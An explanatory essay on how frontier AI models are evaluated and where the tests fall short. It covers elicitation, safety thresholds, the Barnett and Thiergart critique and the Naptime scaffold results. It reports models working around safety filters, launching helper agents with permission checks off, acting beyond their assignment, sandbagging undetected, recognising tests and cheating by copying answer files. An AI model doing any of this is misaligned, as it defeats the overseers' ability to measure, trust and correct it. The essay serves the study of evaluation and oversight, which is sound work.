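# Incremental safety measures for frontier AI and the evaluation problems they leave unsolved

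## How frontier AI models are tested and what the results decide

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, test each one for dangerous abilities and bad behavior before releasing it, and use the results to decide what safeguards it needs and who can access it. The tests have known gaps, which developers, outside evaluators and lawmakers have been trying to narrow incrementally through harder tests, deeper access for outsiders, published risk assessments, audits, incident disclosure and more cautious limits.

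A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. An alignment evaluation measures a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice, especially when it could cause harm. A model may be able to forge the results of an experiment, for example, but hardly ever do it. Both kinds of test are necessary because harm can arise in two ways. Misuse is harm that people do with a model, as when a criminal gets it to write ransomware. Misalignment is a model pursuing ends that its developers and users would reject, as when a software agent disables a monitor that keeps interrupting its work. For misuse, the main unknown is the model's capability, because the criminal already has the intent, while for misalignment, propensity matters as much as capability.

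### One model's path to release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, along with the *System Card* (2026), a long document of test results that also describes how the model was developed. The company first trained the model on a mixture of web text, other datasets and text written by other models, then trained it further to act as an assistant in line with a set of written principles. During training, engineers saved snapshots, which are copies of the model at successive stages, and tested several of them. One was a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers need such a version because they can't tell what a model knows about dangerous viruses if it refuses every question about them.

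The biology capability evaluations were the most elaborate. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic also had specialists try to plan attacks with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the help would save an expert meaningful time. One chemist rated it 0. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4, which denotes insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist.

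To assess the alignment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied largely on an automated audit of the model's behaviour and on records of its use by staff. Internal use comes before release and carries its own risks, since the model may be working inside the company's systems. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki's notes on an earlier model's system card, reports that Anthropic delayed that model's internal use as an agent for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks, one of which replayed a week of real coding requests. Monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found that the model worked around safety filters or launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. Anthropic judged that in these cases the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no aim of its own.

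Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was one of the outside testers and had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. Its access included the model's visible reasoning (also called its chain of thought), which is the text a model writes while working out an answer. This text can reveal what a model has noticed, such as that a file it is about to edit looks like part of a test. Even so, METR (2026) relied less on its own few tests than on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Outside testers also may not see the final version of a model. METR (2026) assessed the next model, Mythos 5.2, using an early snapshot and recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before release.

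Governments also test models before release, through Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the British institute could not properly check the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for them. When the institute tested OpenAI's later model Astra, it found that the model sometimes took actions outside its assignment, including simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when the testers had spelled out the limits. A test of skill alone would have missed this alignment problem. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deceptive behaviour, was another outside tester of Astra, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

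Anthropic released one model in two forms. The general public got Claude Fable 5.1, with filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters. A company can also withhold a model from general release. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model's abilities had grown so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

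### From a score to a decision

A company's safety framework connects a test result to such a decision. The framework is a policy on catastrophic risks, which California law now requires large developers to publish. It centers on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) propose that when a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards should have to reach a matching level, and the company should pause if it cannot. They graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best, Anthropic's, scored 34% and the median was 18%, partly because companies used phrases like "may consider" where an outsider would want a commitment.

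OpenAI applied one of these frameworks, its *Preparedness Framework*, to its model Astra. The framework deals with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to count as Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and that it was pausing whatever internal work with the model did not yet meet stricter security rules. After more tests, it confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. OpenAI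 released Astra two days later with stronger protections.

The result therefore changed what OpenAI did before release. But the company had worked out the threshold more fully than its response to a model reaching it. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted that OpenAI had yet to specify what reaching Critical would trigger. The company was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

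Most verdicts also involve more judgment than the word "threshold" suggests. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, concerns significant help to people with basic training in making known weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether a model has crossed this line, and treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had. The higher, CB-2, concerns replacing the rare experts a team would need for a new weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment, among other failings. It did not base that conclusion on any single score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, complained about the same procedure when Mythos 5.2 came out: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the CB-2 verdict and thought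 most such decisions good, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the answer. That request is reasonable, and in 2024 the UK institute set itself the goal of defining in advance which results would count as crossing a line.

A verdict that a model falls below a threshold usually serves as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues list the usual forms. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Arguments from lack of ability are the ones that lean hardest on capability evaluations, and they often need two premises:

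1. An ability that does not show up in tests cannot be used for harm, whether by an attacker or by the model itself.
2. Warning signs appear before the dangerous ability does, early enough for the developer to respond.

The first premise is about the current model, and the second justifies a company's continuing to build the next one. Critics argued in 2024 that testing cannot establish either premise.

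### An invented example

Suppose a company promises to add safeguards once a model can solve 20 hacking tasks in a set of 100. It tests its new model, which solves five, and concludes that it needs no new safeguards.

If the tasks are a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones, a score of five out of 100 makes it very likely that the model's success rate on the whole pool is below 12%, so chance is not the main worry. The decision could still be wrong, because it also depends on four other things.

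The tasks have to represent the real danger, and 20% has to be a sensible threshold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warned in 2024 that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area is little evidence about the others. Anthropic has the same problem in biology, where one of its tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, well below the level Anthropic had set for even low concern. But Anthropic also thinks the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and pass some that would not, which makes a low score weak evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

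The company must also have tested the model at its best. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, such as giving it a password-cracking program and a second try at each task. Much of it consists of building a better scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and what better elicitation would have produced, and it can be large even when the better methods are simple. If a model has a 5% chance of solving any given task on each try, five independent tries per task would let it solve about 23% of the tasks, which is above the threshold. An attacker could make use of the extra tries because a successful break-in shows which one worked. A model that always solves the same five of 100 tasks and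 never the other 95 would gain nothing from more tries, but one run through the test cannot distinguish it from the first model.

A score of 5% is therefore a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much. To make its decision, the company needs an upper bound, a guarantee that the model can do no more than some amount, and this is hard to establish. METR (2026) tried to get one quickly by running Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the model did too well. METR instead used trends and a little information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. The UK institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling of what a determined attacker might get out of a model. OpenAI could establish that Astra was dangerous by watching it succeed,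 but a model's failure may only reflect poor testing.

Test results also depend on whether the model was trying. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, as when a model that expects a high hacking score to bring restrictions gets some answers wrong on purpose. Anthropic's monitoring found no instance of it in Mythos 5.1, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether monitors would notice sandbagging. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could sandbag without getting caught when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag, but it does make a clean record from the monitors weaker evidence than it used to be.

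A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell tests from ordinary work. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, for instance because the company in the scenario has an implausible name. It affects alignment evaluations most directly, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere. Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness with tools that read a model's internal activity. In the latest results, these readings linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount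 the good results.

Scores can also be too high. A model cheats when it raises its score by exploiting flaws in the test or breaking its rules instead of doing the task, such as by finding the answer file on the test machine and copying it. If the model in the example got three of its five solutions that way, the company might correct the score to 2%. But finding a file that the testers meant to keep out of reach takes some hacking skill, which the corrected score doesn't count.

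Finally, the next model must not jump past the line. If a model scores 5% on a test and its successor scores 40% after some months of training, the company has had no warning, and any staff who used the new model in the meantime did so without the safeguards. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins for this reason, which here would mean putting the line well below the level at which real harm begins. In the Astra case, OpenAI had some warning that Critical might follow, because earlier models had reached High, and it caught the change before release. But it learned of the change from tests over a few days in August, and then had to pause internal work that was already under way.

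The company in the example could easily allow five tries per task, invite METR to repeat the test with full access to the visible reasoning, or lower the line to 10%. These measures are incremental because they improve the evidence or add caution without settling what the model can do or would do. If the extra tries raised the score to 12%, the company would know that the model is more capable than it had thought, though the score would still be only a lower bound on its capability. Under the lower line, the company would then add the safeguards.

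## The 2024 argument that testing has limits, and its five recommendations

Safety cases that rest on a model's lack of ability assume that tests would reveal a dangerous ability and that warning signs would come before it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testing can guarantee neither. Their paper reports no new experiments. It divides the problem by whether the model already exists, and by whether the harm would come from people misusing it or from the model acting on its own. Testing works best for human misuse of an existing model.

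### What testing can do

Success on a test conclusively shows a minimum level of ability, which any safeguards must be able to handle. Barnett and Thiergart caution that test scores may not predict real-world performance. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of similar ones, but real attacks aren't limited to such questions. The model may do much better in the real world if the test tasks were too narrow or ruled out an approach the evaluators hadn't considered.

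The paper also grants that testing could, in principle, show that an existing model adds little to the risk of misuse. Attackers can exploit only the abilities they find, so evaluators just need to search better than the attackers do, even if they miss some of what the model could do. If a team that outperforms every likely attacker can't get a workable attack out of the model, the attackers probably can't either.

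To get that lead, evaluators may need tools that attackers lack. They can use a helpful-only version of the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further, on examples of the dangerous task. Ordinary users reach the model only through the company's servers, with refusals and filters in place. If evaluators who can retrain the model still fail, an attacker who can only write prompts will probably fail too.

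By this reasoning, a test result is reliable only if the model's weights, the numbers set by training, are neither stolen nor published. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's filters and retrain it. Suppose that evaluators spend a month fine-tuning a model on virology and conclude that it would not help a novice make a weapon. A foreign intelligence service then steals the weights and fine-tunes the model for a year, with better data and classified expertise. The evaluators' result no longer limits what attackers can do with the model, because it assumed that attackers would have weaker tools than the evaluators.

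Barnett and Thiergart thought that no evaluations in 2024 met these conditions. Security at the leading companies was far from able to stop a determined state, and outsiders couldn't estimate how skilled such a state was because that information is classified. They also suggested that skilled attackers might not bother to coax help from a model less capable than themselves. That offers little reassurance about hacking now that OpenAI has found that Astra meets its Critical threshold.

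### Four limits

A model's failure on a test does not put an upper bound on its ability, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got its best performance. A new scaffold once raised an unchanged model's success at exploiting one kind of software flaw from 5% to 71%. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can also learn a skill from material it reads while working, which is called in-context learning. If a dangerous job takes five skills and a model narrowly fails the test for each, it looks safe, yet a good manual might teach it enough to pass all five. Misuse depends only on the abilities that people can bring out, but a misaligned model might also use abilities that no human tester found.

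Forecasting later models is harder still, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. Developers look instead for precursor capabilities, easier abilities that should appear on the way to a dangerous one, such as basic programming before the writing of complicated malicious code. While the precursor is absent, they assume that a certain amount of further development is safe, and they test again before reaching the end of it. Things can then go in one of three ways:

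1. The warning comes in time. A test finds the precursor while the dangerous ability is still far enough off for the developer to add safeguards.
2. The warning comes too late for the testing schedule. The precursor does appear first, but the gap is shorter than the interval between tests, and the dangerous ability arrives before the next one.
3. There is no warning. The precursor and the dangerous ability arrive together, perhaps because a single underlying improvement produced both, or the dangerous ability arrives without the precursor.

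More frequent tests would help if the gap is short, but not if there is no gap. The gap can also close without any new training, because a better elicitation method may raise both abilities at once. The Astra case fell between the first two outcomes, since OpenAI had some warning but not enough to act before internal work began. A complete lack of warning need not be disastrous for misuse, since the developer can test the finished model and decide not to release it. But that may be too late for misalignment, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal use.

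The third limit concerns misaligned models themselves. There is no human attacker to serve as a yardstick for ability, and evaluators also need to know the model's propensities. One proposed remedy for sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on examples of success until it shows what it can do. This may work for known software flaws, but if the model can find a kind of flaw that no human has discovered, nobody has examples to train it on. To test propensities, evaluators can set honeypots, situations in which the model could apparently do harm unobserved. If the model tries to do harm, evaluators have found a problem, but if it doesn't, it may be well aligned or may have recognised the test.

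Finally, evaluators can test only for dangers that someone has thought of. A language model also trained on genetic data might spot a biological threat that no specialist has considered. This problem resembles the missing upper bound but needs a different remedy, because trying harder on a hacking test can narrow the elicitation gap in hacking but doesn't help with an ability that has no test. Barnett and Thiergart expected the problem to grow if AI systems took over AI research, since people might then no longer understand the work well enough to know what to test for.

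### The five recommendations

The paper concludes that evaluations should not be the main way of ensuring that AI is safe. On what should be done instead, it says, "Unfortunately, we do not have an adequate answer." The argument therefore shows what evidence is missing, but not that anything else could supply it. The paper describes its five recommendations as preliminary and incremental.

The first recommendation is that third parties audit models with the same access as the developer. That includes fine-tuning, helpful-only versions, the best scaffolds, and base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The outsiders would test first, the developer would test next, and the outsiders would then review the developer's work and follow up. METR had ten days with Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on material from Anthropic, which fell well short of this. Audits with full access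 would narrow the elicitation gap, and the outsiders might think of dangers the company had missed. But auditors who found nothing would still have no upper bound on the model's capabilities, and a model that recognised the test could fool them.

Conservative red lines are limits set well below the level of real danger. A developer commits to halt on reaching one until it can make a principled case for safety. Trusted outsiders should be able to verify the commitment, which should cover forecasts as well as existing models. Barnett and Thiergart expected that once a test result crossed the line, there would be strong pressure to accept a quick and incomplete fix or to argue that the science was too immature to justify stopping. OpenAI's pause over Astra was narrower than the halt they had in mind, because it covered only internal work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A low line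 makes some allowance for poor elicitation and leaves more time between warning and danger, but nobody knows how low it needs to be, because that depends on the size of the elicitation gap. A low line also doesn't help if the danger comes without a precursor.

Layered security would protect the model's weights from theft by outsiders, including states, and by insiders, and would stop the model from copying itself out. It would keep any conclusions from misuse testing valid by denying attackers the tools that only evaluators were supposed to have. It would add no information about the model, so its abilities, propensities and unforeseen dangers would remain as uncertain as before.

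Of the five recommendations, continuous monitoring for signs of misalignment most directly addresses the problem of propensities. In real use, a model encounters situations that no tester would have thought to stage, and clear evidence of misbehaviour could help rival companies and governments agree on the risk. As with honeypots, though, finding no misalignment would not establish that a model is aligned.

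The last recommendation is to research the risks and how to reduce them, so that safety no longer depends mainly on capability evaluations. It is the only one of the five that could remove a limit instead of working around it, but it doesn't specify a method or date.

### Making developers defend their assumptions

A month earlier, in *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) had proposed a way for regulators to handle tests with these weaknesses. Regulators would require a developer that cites a test as evidence of safety to publish and defend the assumptions behind that inference. Barnett and Thiergart list three such assumptions for an existing model and judge each separately for the two kinds of risk.

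| Assumption | Can developers defend it for misuse? | Can they defend it for a model acting on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Possibly, if they can find every route that attackers could | Much harder, as the model may notice routes that humans do not |
| A model that fails the test task would fail the real one | Possibly, with deep knowledge of how attackers work | Unclear, as the model may succeed in a way no human would |
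| Evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability | Possibly, if they have tools that users lack | Unclear, as they must get close to the model's true limit |

Forecasts about future models need seven assumptions. Three extend the rows of the table to future dangers and to precursors. The other four are that the precursors are necessary for the dangerous ability, that the gap between the two is large enough, that evaluators track everything that raises capability, and that the forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart thought only the tracking looked feasible, provided that companies reported honestly. A record of good forecasts would give some confidence in new ones, but no such record existed, and there might be few generations of models in which to build one before models became dangerous.

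Outside experts would review the published defences. Development would stop if tests revealed an unacceptable danger, or if the reviewers found a defence inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

This goes well beyond a disclosure rule, because by the paper's own account several of the assumptions can't be defended at present. A regulator that applied the standard honestly would therefore have to halt work on any system it classed as high-risk. A reader who finds that too drastic could still support the duty to publish, which would show exactly where a safety case relies on judgment. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) is a later proposal with a similar structure and a softer standard. Under that standard, the evidence an assessor should demand depends on how severe and reversible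 the possible errors are and on what the alternatives would be, and action can be justified even when the evidence leaves more than one explanation open.

### Which limits are permanent

Barnett and Thiergart call the limits they identify in testing fundamental "within the current paradigm", meaning the practice of measuring ability through observed behaviour. They apply this description both to limits that every behavioural test has and to limits that tests had in 2024.

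The upper bound is missing partly for logical reasons. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a version of this limit, starting from the differences that an evaluator and a model can each perceive. Suppose the model can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can, and knows how the evaluator sees them. It can then work out how a less perceptive model would answer and give the same answer, and the evaluator can't detect the difference from its behaviour. But a model can't pretend to perceive more than it does. If it can't distinguish a harmless DNA sequence from a dangerous one, it has to treat them alike, and an evaluator who can distinguish them will notice. Tests can therefore establish a minimum for what a model perceives, but not a maximum unless the model cooperates. Harder elicitation won't expose a model that imitates a less perceptive one perfectly, though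 a more perceptive evaluator can catch flaws in an imperfect imitation.

The proof allows the model any strategy, however difficult, and Mahran leaves open whether a real model could compute a flawless imitation. The permanent limit is therefore only that no behavioural test can rule out a model that hides its abilities perfectly. Repeated failure is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model is trying or is bad at hiding what it can do.

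Evaluators can sometimes calculate how much evidence a clean result provides. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives harmful replies to a certain share of prompts. If the true share is 1%, the chance of 299 harmless replies in a row is below 5%, so a clean run of that length is good evidence of a lower rate. If the rate is either one in 1,000 or half that, a clean run of 520 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter. When the higher rate is below about one in 70,000 and the alternative is again half that, even 100,000 clean replies can't halve the odds of the higher rate.

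Catastrophic failures may well be that rare. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers found that the tests did not justify this claim. They noted that systems capable of severe harm usually have to show failure rates of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this through black-box testing alone, in which testers see only a system's inputs and outputs. Showing such a rate would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

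All these figures assume that the test prompts resemble real ones and that the model treats both the same way. They also concern how often harm occurs, whereas the missing upper bound concerns whether any method could cause it. Kaur finds that a clean run on ordinary prompts, however long, provides almost no evidence on that second question. A better procedure can provide much more. If a method would elicit harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single clean result divides the odds of danger by nine. An ordinary benchmark might need about 4,400 prompts to reduce the odds as much. Evaluators could estimate such detection rates by hiding an ability in a model and counting how often their methods recover it, although an ability that people have hidden may be easier to find than one a model conceals by itself. This limit comes from the current state of testing methods,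 so better methods would change it.

The problem with forecasting is also mostly that nobody knows how reliable precursors are, not that they have been proved unreliable. Companies have released many models since 2024 and could check their earlier predictions against them, though even accurate predictions would not rule out a sudden breakthrough.

Testing for propensities faces both a permanent problem and a practical one. Predicting behaviour in untested situations always requires extrapolation. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises this, but grants that tests can find failures and give evidence of good behaviour within the conditions they cover. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, prove that an average score can't reveal whether a model behaves differently when it is in a test. In their worked example, a model schemes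 in 5% of test runs, below the 10% limit, but in 25% of runs in ordinary use, so the claim that it is safe is false.

They propose running the same tasks in test-like and ordinary-looking settings, comparing the results, and limiting the safety claim to what the comparison supports. This answers part of the objection, but it requires an ordinary-looking setting that the model does not detect as a test. If nobody can build one, they recommend that the auditor record the difference as undetermined.

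Testers could leave this paradigm altogether by looking inside the model. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives limits for testers who see only behaviour, especially when dangerous situations rarely arise in testing, and shows that measuring the model's internals can overcome them. In practice, such measurements are not yet dependable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, found that methods for explaining a model's workings rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when used incorrectly. Mahran adds that an internal probe can't prove that a model lacks a distinction between two states if the probe itself blurs them.

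### The case for a science of evaluation

Apollo Research drew a more hopeful conclusion from many of the same facts. It had already called for a "science of evals", in which testing would mature from exploratory work into rigorous standards, as other engineering fields have. In *The Evals Gap* (2024), published a few weeks before the paper on what evaluations can and cannot do, it said that the available tests fell short of what rigorous safety claims require. Existing tests were little more than spot checks, and even a leading one could be flawed. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems, turned out to contain a significant number that were unsolvable or badly specified. Apollo Research conceded that it had no principled way to measure "how hard we tried" or to put an upper bound on a model's ability.

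It nonetheless held that more people, money and time could close the gap. It asked for funding to develop tests, since running them is often only about a tenth of the work. It also asked for funding for the underlying science and for market incentives to build better tests. Most of the shortfall it described does look fixable with effort. The exception is the missing upper bound, and readers objected on that point. One suspected Apollo of concluding that good evaluations must be possible because everyone needs them.

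Lucas Teixeira, a researcher who did not work on evaluations, made the objection more precise by arguing that no suite of tests could establish that a model will never do a given thing, no matter what elicitation methods people invent later. Even with better tests, a library of elicitation methods and good data on past improvements, experts would still have to judge informally whether the chance of catastrophe was acceptable. Teixeira thought that would be better than the present situation and worth working for, but he would not count it as solving elicitation. This kind of informal judgment is also close to the procedure Mowshowitz complained about in Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2.

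Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo replied that he thought strict guarantees were unattainable but probabilistic predictions were achievable. Evaluators might record what a million dollars' worth of elicitation produced, then predict what ten or a thousand times that spending would produce, allowing for better methods. If the upper end of the predicted range crossed a threshold, the developer would treat the model as dangerous. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, thought the work was worth doing even if it failed. Evaluators would either find regular trends and could put an informal upper bound on the chance of catastrophe, or find none, which would be a reason for developers to be more cautious.

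The reply is a good one for misuse, because a regulator doesn't need certainty to restrict a model, and the resources needed to elicit a capability are a sensible measure of what an attacker could do. It works much less well for a model that conceals its abilities, because a trend in what testers have extracted is weak evidence of what the model has withheld. A year later, Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that recognition of tests had risen from 2% to 20.6% between early and late snapshots of one experimental model. According to the paper, evaluations now provided "much lower signal", and it was unclear how to fix this, since any remedy might only make the awareness less visible.

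Apollo uses "evaluation gap" to mean a shortage of tests. Bengio and colleagues use it more broadly, to mean that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. They give three reasons. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and no one can anticipate every way a model might fail. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

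The gap can run in either direction. Bengio and colleagues observe that tests often seem to overstate a model's practical usefulness, because real work is messier than a benchmark, but may understate danger because of the missing upper bound. A company therefore can't correct for the gap by discounting every score by the same amount. Bengio and colleagues describe layered safeguards as sturdier than any single measure, and note that governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. Vishwarupe and colleagues object that the review describes the gap but provides no method for deciding which safety claims still hold despite it.

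Some of the dispute over upper bounds will matter less as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would argue that models were incapable of serious harm, and that developers would have to abandon this argument as models crossed dangerous thresholds. OpenAI can already no longer make it about Astra's hacking, so its case for release has to rest on safeguards and on how the model tends to behave. Barnett and Thiergart thought such tendencies were the hardest thing to establish by testing.

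## Better elicitation: the same model tested harder

In April 2024, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests in which language models attacked small programs. Some of the programs had a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an overlong input overwrite the data next to its allotted memory. To pass, a model had to write an input that changed a neighbouring number to a value within a set range. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, averaged 0.05 out of 1. The paper concluded that the models tested, as they stood, "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense".

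Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, ran GPT-4 Turbo on the same tests without retraining it, using a scaffold called Naptime. The model averaged 0.71 with one attempt at each test and 1.00 with ten.

The test gives half marks for changing the number to a wrong value, so these scores can overstate the share of flaws that the model fully exploited. When Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's procedure, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 on one try and 0.20 with the best of 20, but all its successes earned only half marks, so it never fully exploited a flaw. With Naptime, a score of 0.71 requires full marks on at least 42% of the tests, and 1.00 requires them on every test. The improvement was therefore larger than a rise from 5% to 71% suggests.

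Meta's procedure gave the model the program's source code and required it to reply at once with an attack, without writing out its reasoning or trying the attack first. Naptime let the model work as human security researchers do, by forming a guess, testing it and revising it. The model could reason in writing, look up parts of the code, run short scripts for exact arithmetic, and watch the program in a debugger as it handled an input. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and Naptime automatically checked whether the attack had worked.

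The size of the gain depended heavily on the model, as the average scores on the buffer overflow tests show:

| Model | Meta's prompt, one try | Meta's prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, one try | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

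GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the scaffold. Glazunov and Brand thought that smaller models struggled to use several tools in a row without a mistake. A scaffold that does little for one model may therefore help its successor a lot, so evaluators can't assume that a method that failed last year will still fail.

Naptime also helped less on a second group of tests, in which the model had to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 under Meta's procedure. Adding a tool that detects memory errors more reliably doubled the score to 0.32 without any change in how the model worked. A single attempt with Naptime raised it only to 0.36. Twenty attempts raised it to 0.76, but Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the programs had an unintended flaw that was much easier to trigger. After they removed it, the score was 0.55.

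The Naptime team also warned that puzzles with a guaranteed flaw are far easier than real security research, where much of the work is knowing where to look. The team soon made progress on real research too, and by November 2024 Naptime's successor had found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program (Willison, 2024).

### Ways to get more out of a model

The easiest method is to change the prompt. Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's stated that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's best-of-20 score with Naptime rose from 0.26 to 0.72. The Naptime scaffold had been of little use to that model until the prompt improved, so testing each method separately can miss gains from combining them.

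A larger compute budget lets a model reason for longer, take more steps or make more attempts. Doubling the step limit from 16 to 32 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's best-of-20 score on the crash tests from about 0.6 to 0.76. Evaluators can also test a helpful-only version of the model. They can also train the model further on the task, which may bring out abilities that no known prompt reveals.

Evaluators can always try something else, so they need a rule for when to stop. METR proposed one in guidelines published in March 2024. Evaluators first improve the model's set-up on practice tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks and sort the remaining failures by cause. Some failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, are easy to fix, and evaluators should fix them or count the attempt as a success. Others have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult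 technical concept. These count as real failures if the evaluators made an honest effort to prevent them on the practice tasks.

The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team tests this by trying to beat their score. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses. The method's weak point is that evaluators must judge whether a failure has an obvious fix, and their judgment depends on what they know how to do. Meta's researchers, for example, could have made this declaration in good faith two months before Naptime.

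### Repeated attempts and clean records

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

Real attempts are often less independent than this. The formula predicts best-of-20 scores of about 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.17 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, based on their one-try scores with Meta's prompt and the fact that every success earned half marks. The actual scores were 0.20 and 0.02. Glazunov and Brand attribute the difference to the GPT models varying their answers more. A model only had to hit a narrow range of input lengths to earn half marks, and more varied answers hit it by luck more often. Evaluators who want to know what 20 attempts can achieve should therefore run 20 attempts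 rather than extrapolate from one.

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the success rate when a model fails every try. If a model fails n times in a row, the highest success rate p that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n. After 100 failures in a row, evaluators can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3% per try.

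A low success rate per try offers less protection if attackers can keep trying. At 3% per try, an attacker has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. To be 95% confident that the attacker's overall chance is below 5%, evaluators need about 58 failures, with no successes, for every attempt the attacker will make.

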